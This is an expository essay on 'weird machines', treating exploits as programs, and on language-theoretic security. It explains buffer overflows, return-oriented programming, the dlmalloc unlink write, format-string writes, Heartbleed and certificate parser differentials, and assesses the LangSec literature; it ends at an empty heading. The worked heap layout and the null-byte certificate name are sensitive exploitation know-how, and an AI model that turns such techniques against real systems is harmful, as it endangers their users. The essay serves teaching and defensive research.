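# Weird machines: exploitation as programming a system's unintended computation

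## What is a weird machine, and in what sense is an exploit a program?

A weird machine is an unintended computer inside a piece of software. Someone using the software normally would never notice it, but an attacker who sends the right inputs can make it carry out computations the software's developers never intended. Such a sequence of inputs is an exploit. The thesis behind the term is that an exploit is a program, written in an odd language, that runs on the weird machine. Sergey Bratus, the Dartmouth College computer scientist who coined the phrase, describes weird machines on his homepage as "unexpected, unintended, or emergent programming models in software or hardware".

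The idea grew out of attacks on programs written in C, which leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and it is easiest to understand through those attacks. Security researchers call the software under attack the target.

### Memory, the stack and the buffer overflow

Memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. A pointer is a value used as an address. The processor also has a few fast storage cells called registers. One of them, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next instruction. The program's state is the contents of memory and the registers at a given moment, and each instruction turns one state into another.

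The stack is a region of memory from which a program removes items in the reverse of the order it added them. When one function calls another, the processor pushes a return address onto the stack, marking where the caller will resume. The called function also keeps its local variables on the stack, a few bytes from the return address. When it finishes, it executes a return instruction, which takes the return address off the stack and jumps there. So the stack mixes a function's working data with a record of where the processor goes next.

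That mixture is dangerous. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, a 1996 tutorial by Aleph One in the hacker magazine Phrack, gives the classic demonstration. A buffer is a block of memory that holds several items of one type, usually characters. The C function `strcpy` copies characters into a buffer until it meets a zero byte, without checking the buffer's size. Aleph One's example passes 255 copies of the letter A to a function whose buffer has room for 16. The surplus overwrites the memory beyond the buffer, including the return address, which becomes 0x41414141 (41 is the hexadecimal code for A). When the function finishes, the processor tries to fetch an instruction from that address, which is outside the program's memory, and the program crashes.

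To exploit a buffer overflow, an attacker can fill the buffer with machine code and overwrite the return address with the address of the buffer. When the function returns, it jumps to the attacker's code. That code traditionally opened a command shell, so attackers call it shellcode.

### States and computing power

A finite-state machine is a fixed set of states together with a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. A mail server that accepts certain commands only after the client has sent a greeting behaves like one. The greeting moves the server from one state to another, and the effect of those commands depends on which state it is in.

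Theorists rank abstract machines by what they can compute. A finite-state machine cannot check whether brackets match if they can nest to any depth, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton can do this because it adds a stack. A Turing machine has unlimited memory that it can read and write freely, and it can compute anything that any known computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. In *Hacking & Computer Science*, a set of slides from 2010, Bratus applies this ranking to attacks, saying that memory corruption can turn a harmless finite-state machine into a Turing-complete environment. Many bugs give an attacker much less computing power than that.

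### Reusing the target's own code

The obvious defense against injected code is to let a region of memory be writable or executable, but never both. Security researchers write this rule as W⊕X, and Microsoft calls it DEP. It prevents shellcode in a buffer from running, so attackers turned to code that was already present. In 1997 Solar Designer pointed an overwritten return address at a function in libc, the standard C library that nearly every Unix program loads. By 2001 other exploit writers, Tim Newsham and Nergal among them, had chained several such calls together. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, replaced the function calls with short runs of instructions. This is return-oriented programming, an exploit technique that chains short pieces of the target's own code so that the attacker need not inject any.

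The chaining works because a return instruction copies the word at the top of the stack into the instruction pointer and moves the stack pointer (the register that marks the top) to the next word. Suppose an attacker has overwritten the stack with a list of addresses, each pointing to a snippet of library code that ends in a return. Each snippet's return then starts the next snippet. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming*, explain the method by asking how one would write programs if the stack pointer did the job of the instruction pointer. The list of addresses is then the program, and each address is an instruction.

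Their unit of construction is the gadget, an arrangement of words on the stack that performs one logical operation. To load a value from memory, for example, the attacker needs two snippets and the value's address on the stack. The first snippet moves the address from the stack into a register, and the second reads memory at that address. On the x86 processors of ordinary PCs, some snippets are instructions that the compiler never produced. x86 instructions vary in length and the processor will start decoding at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one instruction yields different ones. Roemer and colleagues found a place in libc where entering a comparison instruction one byte late gives a memory write, two small register operations and a return.

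They also wrote a high-level language for such attacks and a compiler that translates it into gadgets. An exploit written this way is clearly a program, because it has source code, a compiler and an instruction set, even though nobody built a processor for the purpose.

### Three weird instructions

Return-oriented programming is the clearest case, but Bratus, Locasto and colleagues argue in *Exploit Programming* (2011), an article for the USENIX magazine ;login:, that attackers had been doing the same sort of thing all along, even in exploits that injected code. They go back to Aleph One's overflow tutorial, whose readers tended to concentrate on the shellcode. The exploit also relied on the target's own code. The target's copying loop carried the attacker's bytes to the return address, and its function's return passed control to the shellcode. Together, the loop and the return amount to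 one operation, roughly "execute what lies at this address", with the address supplied by the input.

Bratus and colleagues call an operation of this kind a weird instruction; exploit writers also call it a "primitive". It is a repeatable effect on the target's state that the attacker can trigger and combine with others. In defense of describing crafted data as code, they point out that ordinary machine code is also data. A processor's circuits do predictable things when certain bytes arrive, and then fetch more bytes. In an exploit, snippets of the target's code play the role of those circuits.

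Their second example deserves working through, because the operation that comes out of it looks nothing like the feature that it comes from.

Programs often need memory in amounts that the programmer cannot know in advance. They get it from an allocator, which hands out chunks of a large area, the heap, through a function called `malloc` and takes them back through one called `free`. The allocator that Doug Lea wrote, which Linux adopted, kept its unused chunks in a doubly linked list. Each free chunk held two pointers, `fd` (forward) and `bk` (backward), to its neighbours on the list. To take a chunk off the list, the allocator made the two neighbours point at each other, which on a 32-bit machine came down to two writes:

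```
put the value bk at address fd + 12
put the value fd at address bk + 8
```

The offsets 12 and 8 are the positions of the `bk` and `fd` fields within a chunk. The operation is harmless as long as `fd` and `bk` are addresses of chunks. But the allocator kept these fields inside the heap, next to the program's own data. *Once upon a free()*, published anonymously in Phrack in 2001, explained the consequences.

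Take two adjacent chunks, A and B. The program reads the attacker's input into A without checking its length, and so the input runs on into B. The attacker wants to write a value V at an address L. After the overflow, memory looks like this:

```
chunk A    header       the allocator's own, untouched
           data         24 bytes of filler from the input
---------  boundary     the input runs on past this point
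chunk B    prev_size    -4        at B + 0
           size         -4        at B + 4
           fd           L - 12    at B + 8
           bk           V         at B + 12
```

Nothing has happened yet. Some time later the program, behaving quite correctly, frees A.

1. The allocator finds the chunk after A, which is B, and checks whether B is free as well, since it merges adjacent free chunks into one.
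2. The flag that records whether B is in use is the lowest bit of the `size` field in the chunk after B. The allocator finds that chunk by adding B's size to B's address. With a size of -4 it moves four bytes backwards, and the field that it reads as the next chunk's `size` is really B's own `prev_size`. The attacker has put -4 there too, an even number, so the lowest bit is 0 and B counts as free.
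3. The allocator therefore removes B from a list that B was never on, and carries out the two writes with the attacker's values in them.

Suppose L is 9000 and V is 5000, so `fd` holds 8988 and `bk` holds 5000. The first write puts 5000 at address 8988 + 12, or 9000, which is what the attacker wanted. The second write puts 8988 at address 5008, an unavoidable side effect.

Bratus and colleagues call this a "weird MOV instruction", after the processor instruction that copies a value from one place to another. They describe the trigger somewhat loosely as the freeing of the overwritten chunk, whereas in the Phrack article the program frees the chunk before it. If L is where the program stores a function's address and V is the address of the attacker's code, the next call to that function runs the attacker's code instead.

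Because the side effect is a second write eight bytes past V, V must be an address in writable memory, so an attacker cannot store just any number. In *Advanced Doug Lea's malloc exploits*, jp (2003) named the operation after this limitation, calling it the "almost arbitrary 4 bytes mirrored overwrite", and gave it an assembly-style mnemonic, aa4bmo. jp also made the instruction reliable enough to build on by filling a block with fake size fields that all lead the allocator back to a single fake chunk, so that a call to `free` almost anywhere in the block triggers the write. In jp's test, the process survived five such stray calls without crashing. The technique was specific to its period. *The Malloc Maleficarum* (Phantasmal Phantasmagoria, 2005) credits two Phrack articles from 2001 with defining this kind of heap attack on Linux and dates a series of patches to late 2004.

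The third weird instruction writes to memory through the C function `printf` and needs no overflow. `printf` prints text from a template, the format string, in which codes beginning with a percent sign stand for values to fill in. It takes those values from the stack in order, whether or not the caller put any there. The code `%n` prints nothing, but makes `printf` write the number of characters printed so far to an address also taken from the stack. Some programs passed text from the user as the format string. An attacker could then include `%n`, pad the output until the count reached the desired number, and make `printf` store that number at whatever address it found on the stack. According to Bratus and colleagues, few people had understood that a printing function could write to memory in this way, and later work refined the technique to write any four bytes to any address.

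Return addresses, heap pointers and format strings all steer the target, and all lie in the same place as data that an outsider supplies. The anonymous Phrack author noticed this and compared them to telephone lines that carry control signals on the same wire as the conversation.

A second resemblance is stronger evidence that these are instructions. The heap bug and the `printf` bug are unrelated programming mistakes, yet both let the attacker write to a chosen address, and whatever the attacker builds on that write need not depend on which bug provided it. jp says that the article's higher-level techniques, which use the heap write to make a remote server disclose its own memory layout, can also be used in format-string exploits. A processor's instruction set similarly lets ordinary programmers write software without caring how the underlying circuits work.

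### From exploit to proof

Bratus and colleagues break the construction of an exploit into three steps. The attacker first identifies structures in the target that let crafted inputs affect its internal state, then distills the effects of those structures into isolated, manageable primitives, and finally combines inputs and primitives into a program that takes over the target's computation. In the heap attack, the structure is the list that the allocator keeps beside user data, the primitive is aa4bmo, and the program is the series of requests that extracts the memory layout and then redirects a function pointer. They thought that by 2011 exploit writers understood the second and third steps well, as a craft, but that the first still depended on knowing where to look. They hoped that language-theoretic security, which treats handling input as recognizing a formal language, would supply a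 method for the first step.

Bratus and colleagues also argue that an exploit is a constructive proof, which establishes that something exists by producing it. The exploit proves that the target can perform a computation people believed it could not, by making the target perform it. Anyone who doubts the result can run the exploit. They add that hackers treat one another's exploits much as mathematicians treat proofs, checking them and looking for reusable tricks, and they describe exploits as in a sense dual to the correctness proofs that exist for software such as seL4, an operating-system kernel.

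The claim explains why exploit writers distrust arguments based on a system's design. A designer usually argues about one layer at a time, but an exploit has to work on the whole system as it runs, with its libraries, its hardware and all their bugs. The claim is a good one, but it has three limits.

An exploit refutes someone's belief about what a system can do, and such beliefs go out of date. Bratus and colleagues tell the story of the Good Times hoax, a warning about an email that would harm the computer of anyone who read it. Experts rightly laughed, because email was then plain text and could not hijack anything. A few years later, mail programs accepted messages with active content, and "do not open mail from strangers" became sensible advice. So "a computation thought impossible" has no fixed meaning until someone writes down what the target is supposed to do, and the 2011 article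 does not offer a general way to do that.

An exploit shows only that the target can do what the exploit made it do, for example open a shell under the attacker's control. Settling whether the underlying weird machine is Turing-complete or can do barely anything else takes a separate construction. Roemer and colleagues built a Turing-complete set of gadgets, but they acknowledge that Turing-completeness often makes little practical difference. On most platforms, a short chain of reused code can switch off the memory protection and then run ordinary machine code, which is Turing-complete anyway. Turing-completeness without code injection matters in practice on devices where nobody can switch off the protection, and they give a voting machine and the iPhone as examples.

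Producing an exploit shows that a system contains a weird machine, but failing to produce one, even after years of trying, is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Where the term came from, and what Dullien added

Bratus first used the expression "weird machines" in an invited talk at RSS in 2009, as he records on his web page *What are Weird Machines?*. It referred there to advanced exploitation as the business of finding an execution model within the target and programming it through crafted inputs. His slogan, in the slides of *What hacker research taught me* for the TROOPERS10 conference, was "One intended machine, endless weird machines". The main case study was the road from return-into-libc to return-oriented programming, and he wondered, with a smiley, whether double-free-oriented programming would come next. (A double free is a bug in which a program frees the same chunk twice.)

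Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, took up the phrase in *Exploitation and state machines*, his talk at the Infiltrate conference in April 2011. He claimed no originality. He thought everyone who had built sophisticated exploits already had parts of the idea, and that somebody ought to write it down. But he started from states, whereas Bratus had started from instructions.

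Dullien describes a program as a finite-state machine. Each interaction moves it from one state to another, and the programmer has a set of valid states in mind, none of which involves executing an attacker's code. When something corrupts memory, the number of possible states grows enormously, and nearly all the new ones are absurd from the programmer's point of view, such as a negative length or a list whose pointers lead nowhere sensible. The program's code has not changed, however, so each further input turns one absurd state into another. The result is a new state machine with a vast number of unknown states, and most of its transitions lead straight to a crash. Dullien remarks that the same is true of any processor, since most of the instructions it could be given at any moment would also cause a crash, and programming consists of picking the ones that don't.

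Exploitation is then, in his words, "setting up, instantiating, and programming the weird machine". Much of the work is in the set-up, before any corruption occurs. The attacker sends harmless inputs that bring the target into a favourable starting state, for example by requesting and releasing memory until the chunk that will overflow lies next to the object the attacker wants to overwrite. The corruption instantiates the weird machine, and further inputs drive it towards a state that violates the target's security. In this account, jumping to shellcode, the goal of Aleph One's tutorial, is a convenience because it replaces a weird machine that is hard to program with the processor, which attackers already know how to program.

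Dullien's worked example never makes that swap. Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, compiled scripts into bytecode, a compact set of instructions for an interpreter inside the browser. The interpreter ran the bytecode on the assumption that only the compiler could have produced it. Dullien gives the attacker a weak bug, which writes a chosen value to an address that is off by a random amount of up to 16 megabytes. The browser has non-executable memory and loads its code at unpredictable addresses. The attacker's script fills about 50 megabytes of heap with compiled functions that call one another, interleaved with data that the attacker controls. Each function repeats `v++`, which compiles to exactly four bytes, and the faulty write always falls on a multiple of four. The write therefore very probably replaces one complete `v++` with a bytecode jump into the attacker's data. From then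 on the interpreter runs the attacker's bytecode. The attacker has injected no machine code and doesn't need to know the address of any. Dullien calls the scenario extremely simplified and the exercise mostly academic, though he expected a comparable bug in Adobe Reader to be moderately easy to exploit.

His account also shows where the comparison with ordinary programming is weakest. A processor comes with a manual and behaves the same way every time, whereas a weird machine depends on the particular application and its state when the attack begins. The attacker may not know that state exactly, because programs that do several things at once leave the heap arranged differently from run to run. Some exploits therefore work only with a certain probability. Bratus and colleagues allow for this by counting as an exploit any sequence of inputs that produces the unexpected computation with at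 least a given probability.

Their article, published eight months after the talk, combines the two pictures. The weird machine consists of the states that corruption makes possible and the transitions between them that an attacker can reliably trigger. Primitives matter because they connect regions of that space that would otherwise be unreachable. The whole space is far too large to map, so in practice researchers study the primitives. Both accounts assume a list of valid states, and any state not on it is weird. In his slides, Dullien left that list to the programmer, and he gave an exact definition only in his 2017 paper.

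## How does language-theoretic security explain where these machines come from?

A program's valid states are hard to list, and few programmers try. Descriptions of its valid inputs are easier to find, because network protocols and file formats usually have a written specification. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, starts from the inputs. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson presented an early version in 2005, as a defense against attacks on databases, and by 2011 Patterson, Len Sassaman, Bratus and others had extended it into a general account of insecure software. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues published that account in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, which appeared in December 2011 in the same issue of ;login: as *Exploit Programming*. They claim that programmers can make software far more secure by keeping its inputs simple to parse, and that nobody can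 in practice secure a system whose inputs are hard to parse.

### Inputs that nobody planned for

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly those strings. The strings can be sequences of bytes, so valid PNG images form a language, as do valid conversations with a mail server. A recognizer is code that decides whether a string belongs to the language. A parser does the same and also works out the string's structure, usually as a tree. Every program that takes input contains a recognizer of some kind, even if its programmer never thought in those terms, because its checks together determine which inputs it processes and which it rejects.

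LangSec traces weird machines to the gap between two languages, the inputs that the programmer considers valid and the inputs that the code actually accepts. If the code accepts more, later parts of the program run on data that their programmer never considered. Their behavior on that data is unspecified, and an attacker can experiment until something useful turns up. Sassaman and colleagues point out that an exploit always arrives as input, so the input-handling code must either contain the bug or let the crafted data through to a bug further inside.

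LangSec explains only part of the heap attack from Phrack. In effect, the target's recognizer accepted strings of any length, although the rest of the program worked only for short ones. This mismatch explains how the attacker's bytes reached the allocator's pointers, but not why overwriting those pointers produces a memory write. LangSec mainly explains how attackers reach the weird machine, and explains less about what the machine can do.

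The gap usually opens because programmers write each check where they need it. One function tests a number before using it as an index, and another, three calls later, tests whether a name is too long. Bratus and Smith (2017), in *Stopping 0-Days with Formal Languages*, call the result a "shotgun parser". Its checks are scattered through the processing code, so no single line marks the point where the input has been fully checked. By the time the last check fails, the program may have already acted on part of the message. Programmers working deep inside such code also can't easily tell which properties of the input the earlier code has established.

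Shotgun parsing is one of seven classes of input-handling weakness distinguished in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016). The others are input-handling code that does more than it needs to, differing interpretations of the same format, incomplete specifications, fields that carry more than one meaning, tolerance of invalid input, and input languages that fit badly into the Chomsky hierarchy, the ranking described below. Momot and colleagues see one of two patterns behind each class. Either a recognizer fails to establish what the program relies on, or two components interpret the same input differently. They proposed new entries for the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, so that an auditor could report a weak parser as a finding in its own right.

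### How much power a recognizer needs

Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the kind of grammar that generates them, and each rank corresponds to the weakest kind of machine that can recognize its languages. The table also separates deterministic context-free languages from the rest of the context-free class, because much of LangSec's advice depends on that distinction. "Membership" is the question of whether a given string belongs to a given language, and "equivalence" is the question of whether two grammars, or two recognizers, describe the same language. A problem is decidable if some program can answer it correctly in every case.

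| Class of language | Weakest machine that recognizes it | Example | Membership | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | ATM packets | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Pushdown automaton that never has a choice of moves | JSON | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free in general | Pushdown automaton that may have to guess | Palindromes (a textbook case) | Decidable | Undecidable |
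| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Messages with length fields of unlimited size | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | PDF files whose embedded scripts eventually finish running | Undecidable | Undecidable |

ATM, a telecommunications standard, cuts traffic into packets of one fixed length. Every field is at a known position, so a finite-state machine can check a packet by counting bytes. JSON, the text format in which most web services exchange data, allows lists inside lists to any depth, so recognizing it requires a stack. Programmers often check nested formats with regular expressions, but these in their basic form describe only regular languages, so such a check will get some inputs wrong.

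The result that equivalence is decidable covers only deterministic context-free languages, and an unambiguous grammar does not guarantee a deterministic language. Even-length palindromes have a grammar that gives each string exactly one parse tree, yet no deterministic pushdown automaton recognizes them. A machine reading a palindrome from left to right has to start matching letters in reverse once it passes the middle, but nothing in the string marks the middle, so it has to guess. These palindromes are a counterexample to the claim in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic.

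A length field is a number that tells the receiver how many bytes of data follow. Real length fields have a fixed width. A two-byte field, for example, allows 65,536 different lengths, so the set of possible messages is finite, and every finite language is regular. The technical report by Sassaman and colleagues instead holds that any grammar in which one element's value influences the structure of another part is at least context-sensitive. That would include most network protocols, among them IP, whose packets carry nearly all internet traffic. A pushdown automaton is indeed too weak for lengths without an upper limit. But the report's proof that PKCS#1, a format for digital signatures, is context-sensitive fails because it takes the length of the message as fixed, which makes the language finite.

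The hierarchy is still a useful guide to how intricate the checking will be. A finite-state machine for a two-byte length field would need a separate state for every count, so programmers instead write a counter and a comparison, and they can forget the comparison.

LangSec's advocates quote the last row of the table most, and it is easy to misread. Any browser can check whether a script is grammatical JavaScript, but no program can determine, for every possible script, whether it will ever finish running. This is the halting problem, and Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. A format that carries programs is therefore undecidable only if "valid" means something like "harmless when run". Bratus and Smith openly adopt that meaning, treating every input as a program and arguing that calling an input valid should be a judgment about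 its effect on the rest of the software. Sassaman and colleagues blur the difference between checking grammar and predicting behavior when they write that Turing-completeness makes validation hopeless because recognizing such languages is undecidable.

Undecidability also doesn't rule out a filter that accepts only a small class of scripts whose behavior is easy to predict and rejects all others, including harmless ones. LangSec's practical advice often follows this approach. To prevent SQL injection, for instance, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the few database queries an application needs and generating a parser that accepts only those.

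### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, is a simple example of insufficient recognition. A computer on an encrypted connection can send a "heartbeat" message to check that the other side is still there. The sender includes a few bytes of its choice, called the payload, and the receiver sends them back. According to *Mismorphism*, by Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues, the protocol involves two lengths, one for the whole message and one for the payload, and OpenSSL did not check that they agreed.

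Suppose an attacker sends a four-byte payload and declares it to be 500 bytes long. Leaving out the padding that real heartbeat messages carry, the exchange looks like this:

```
declared payload length    500
actual payload             bird     (4 bytes)
server's reply             bird  +  the next 496 bytes of its memory
```

Those 496 bytes could contain anything the server had recently handled, including passwords and private keys. This is a weird instruction that reads memory. The attacker chooses how much to read but not where to read from. Because the server keeps running normally, the attacker can repeat the read as often as they like.

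Heartbleed fits LangSec's diagnosis well. Comparing the stated payload length with the actual length requires looking at the whole message, and a recognizer that did this first would have rejected the message before any code copied the payload. Heartbleed is therefore good evidence for checking input completely before using it. It doesn't support the argument from undecidability, because the check takes only one comparison.

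The specification called for the missing comparison, and Anantharaman and colleagues look for the cause of the omission in what people believe about a protocol. They define a mismorphism as a mapping between two representations of the same thing, such as a designer's idea of a protocol and the running code, that loses a property it should have preserved. They write it as a statement together with the parties who disagree about whether it is true. For Heartbleed, the statement is that the program performs the length check, and the parties are the designer, the implementor and an "oracle", which stands for the facts. Anantharaman and colleagues regard mismorphisms as the source of all weird instructions.

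Anantharaman and colleagues apply the scheme to eleven known vulnerabilities. Five, including Heartbleed, are missing checks. Two more come from parsers wrongly assumed to be equivalent. Others come from code that acts on partly checked input, or that treats the same number as signed in one place and unsigned in another. Unlike the formal theory, the scheme accounts for recognizers that are trivial to write but missing because each programmer thinks another one wrote them. It is a thin explanation, though, because almost every bug involves somebody's false belief. It also doesn't show which party is mistaken when three appear in the formula, a limit that Anantharaman and colleagues acknowledge.

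### Two parsers, one certificate

Many messages pass through more than one program. Each program has to accept the right inputs, and all of them have to interpret those inputs the same way. When two programs interpret the same input differently, LangSec researchers call this a parser differential.

The classic case is X.509, the standard format for the certificates that browsers use to verify they have reached the right website. Each certificate states that a public key belongs to a name such as www.bank.com. A certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name, and browsers accept the authority's signature. The authority and the browser run different software, so at least two parsers read every certificate.

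*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) examined how hard it is to validate the names in certificate requests. Part of the difficulty came from ASN.1, the notation underlying X.509. According to Sassaman and colleagues, parsers are hard to generate automatically from its specification, so programmers had written them by hand. Kaminsky and colleagues looked at unusual ways of writing names and found many vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker claim a certificate for any site.

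One of them exploits the zero byte. The attacker owns badguy.com and requests a certificate for this name, where `\0` stands for a byte with the value zero:

```
www.bank.com\0.badguy.com
```

1. The authority's software stores a string together with its length, so it reads the whole name. It sees an address under badguy.com, which the attacker really does control, and the authority signs.
2. A vulnerable browser stops at the zero byte, as `strcpy` does, so it reads www.bank.com and ignores the rest.
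3. The attacker can now pose as the bank with a properly signed certificate.

The researcher Moxie Marlinspike found the same flaw independently. An attacker can exploit another vulnerability without special bytes, using a certificate that lists several names: www.badguy.com, www.bank.com, www.bank2.com and finally an asterisk, which stands for any name. OpenSSL returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site.

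Kaminsky and colleagues turned this into a general method, the parse tree differential attack. A researcher gives two implementations the same input and compares the parse trees they build. Every difference is a possible vulnerability. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such a method finds clusters of flaws, while the zero-byte trick looks like a random bug when seen on its own.

Parser differentials existed before the term did. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that an attacker could arrange network traffic so that a monitoring system and the computer it protected would reassemble it into different conversations. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a more recent case, "Psychic Paper", a flaw in Apple's iOS that came to light in 2020. The system contained at least four parsers for XML, a text format for structured data,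 and three of them disagreed about malformed comment markers. An app could grant itself permissions that Apple had never approved by listing them where one parser skipped them as a comment and another read them as real.

These cases don't fit well with the picture of a single program in an absurd state. Neither the certificate authority's software nor the browser has to enter a state that its own programmer would find strange. The unintended behavior comes from the two together, so calling it a weird machine requires treating the pair as the target.

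The last column of the table gives LangSec's theoretical explanation. Components that exchange messages need equivalent parsers, but above the deterministic context-free level, no general procedure can check whether two parsers are equivalent. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep messages between components at or below that level. The advice is sensible, but this undecidability result supports it less directly than they suggest.

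The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every pair of grammars. People may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, and two programs that share one parser agree automatically. More seriously, equivalence in the theorem means that two recognizers accept the same strings. In the zero-byte case, the authority and the browser both accept the certificate but interpret it differently.

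Very simple languages can have the same problem. A web address can end in a list of settings, such as `user=alice&user=bob`. A finite-state machine can recognize such lists, so it is easy to check whether two parsers accept the same ones, but the standard does not specify which value to use when a name occurs twice. Servers choose differently, and Sassaman and colleagues note in their report that attackers can use the difference to get past filters. A vulnerability in Android's handling of ZIP archives similarly arose from duplicate file names. Keeping a language simple makes it easier to compare parsers, but a specification still has to define what each valid string means.

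### Against accepting liberally

In his 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data reliably, Jon Postel told implementers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This became one of the internet's founding maxims and helped programs by different people work together, but it looks like bad advice if differing parsers are dangerous. A receiver that repairs malformed messages in its own way accepts a private dialect of the protocol, which other programs then have to accommodate. Sassaman and colleagues mention web servers that deliberately implemented an encryption protocol incorrectly to work with Internet Explorer.

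In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) blame how people have read the principle more than the principle itself. Postel asked implementers to tolerate technical errors where the meaning was still clear, which a strict reader can take as forbidding guesses about ambiguous messages. A 1989 standard that repeated the principle also told implementers to assume a network full of malevolent entities. In the standard's example of good tolerance, a program keeps running when it receives a fifth error code, although the specification lists only four. An error code has a fixed length, so an unknown value doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message, but a damaged length field makes the program misread everything after it.

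Their "patch" begins "Be definite about what you accept." It goes on to ask programmers to treat valid inputs as a formal language, to generate the recognizer from the grammar, and to regard computing power in input handling as a privilege that they should reduce wherever possible. Together with the earlier articles this gives the LangSec program for design:

- Choose the simplest input language that does the job, and a parser no stronger than that language requires.
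- Recognize the whole input before any other code acts on it.
- Give every component that reads the format the same grammar.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus tell designers to keep languages regular or at most context-free, without length fields. This advice is so strict that IP itself counts as badly designed. A vendor whose program rejects files that a competitor's program opens will also get complaints from customers.

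The argument about power also has a gap. Sassaman and colleagues say that most input-handling code is in effect a Turing machine, and that attackers inherit this power when they take over the code. But a simple grammar does not by itself make the underlying machine weaker. If a programmer writes a recognizer for a regular language in C and gets a buffer size wrong, the attacker can use the full power of the processor. To limit that power, the recognizer itself has to be confined. The *Halting Problems* article proposes hardware that would reconfigure itself to offer a parser only a finite-state machine or a pushdown automaton. Without such confinement, a simple language helps because people are more likely to write its recognizer correctly.

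### Tools and results

Programmers make these mistakes when they write parsers by hand, so LangSec researchers have put much of their effort into tools that make hand-written parsers unnecessary. One such tool, Hammer, is a library for building parsers out of small pieces, in code that looks much like the grammar it implements. It works on individual bits as well as characters, which suits network packets and images, and programmers can use it from C, Java, Python and several other languages. LangSec's home page, *The View from the Tower of Babel*, describes the main trial of this approach, in which a team wrote a parser for DNP3, a complicated protocol for controlling power grids and other industrial plant. Unlike other implementations, the parser withstood state-of-the-art fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many malformed inputs.

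That experiment is the right kind because it compares a LangSec parser with ordinary ones, but it is the developers' own report and covers only one protocol. Another small result concerns Crema, a programming language that is deliberately not Turing-complete. KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible executions, covered more of a mail-protocol parser written in Crema than of the equivalent parser in the mail server qmail, while exploring fewer states. This supports the claim that input-handling code is easier to verify when it is less computationally powerful.

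The largest attempt was SafeDocs, which the American defense research agency DARPA started in 2018. It aimed to define safer subsets of existing file formats, beginning with PDF, and to build tools for those subsets. PDF is a fair test of whether anyone can make a bad input language safe, because it has accumulated features for decades and can contain scripts. DaeDaLus, which its developers described in 2024, generates parsers from format descriptions for the same purpose.

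None of these results measures the promised benefit of fewer exploitable flaws in software that people actually use, and adoption has been too low to tell. The movement had reached its tenth workshop at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy by May 2024, but Ali and colleagues, who are sympathetic to LangSec, wrote in 2021 that developers had not adopted it much as far as they knew. They also knew of no study of whether its tools are usable, and suspected that such a study would explain the poor uptake. This evidence is too weak to support the claim on the LangSec home page that the approach is "the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs".

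### Well-formed input that does harm

Ali and colleagues also provide the most useful test of the thesis. They took ten flaws from the summer of 2020 and asked whether LangSec would have stopped each one. They chose flaws in input handling, so the selection favors LangSec.

Three cases were plain failures to reject bad input. In one, a 20-year-old networking library used in a vast number of embedded devices sized a buffer using a length from the attacker's message, then wrote a host name into it that was too long to fit. A recognizer would have rejected the message as malformed.

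A larger group of flaws involved well-formed input. A photograph in a normal color format contained a pixel whose values caused an overflow when certain Android phones calculated its brightness. Setting the photograph as wallpaper made the phone restart endlessly. Attackers could exploit SigRed, a 17-year-old flaw in Microsoft's domain name server, with valid records. The server calculated a record's length as a 16-bit number, but an attacker could use the format's compression to build a record whose length didn't fit in 16 bits. The server then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Crafted but valid emails gave attackers control of Apple's mail app without the owner opening anything.

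In these cases, a recognizer that followed the specification would have accepted the attacker's input. Ali and colleagues reply that the specification is at fault. The programmer can tighten the grammar until it describes only inputs the code handles correctly, or fix the code so that it correctly handles every input the grammar allows.

Either remedy would work, but both require knowing about the bug. A rule limiting the size of records after decompression would have stopped SigRed, but anyone who could have thought of that rule could have used a larger integer instead. Ali and colleagues accept that the field needs better tools for finding such mismatches. But checking that a program handles every input its grammar permits means deciding whether one language contains another, which is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages.

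Bratus and Smith's definition counts any input that causes unexpected computation as invalid, which seems to avoid the difficulty. But if "valid" means "safe for this program", every attack through input is a failure of recognition by definition, and the thesis no longer predicts anything. To make predictions, it needs a grammar that someone wrote down before looking at the bugs.

Other flaws have little to do with the form of the input. Ali and colleagues list null-pointer errors, integer overflows and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. LangSec prevents these only when an illegal input triggers them. Treating the whole conversation with a program as the input might extend this protection for a simple server, and Sassaman and colleagues do treat protocols as sequences of messages whose order can be right or wrong. But in a browser, a legitimate script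 can cause a use-after-free by doing legitimate things in an unlucky order. To prevent that, the recognizer would have to predict what scripts do, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general.

LangSec's founders never claimed that it offers complete protection. Sassaman and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the code an attacker can reach but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable". Ali and colleagues recommend combining LangSec with memory protection and other tools. The evidence supports LangSec if it is taken to promise only partial protection.

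### When the parser is right

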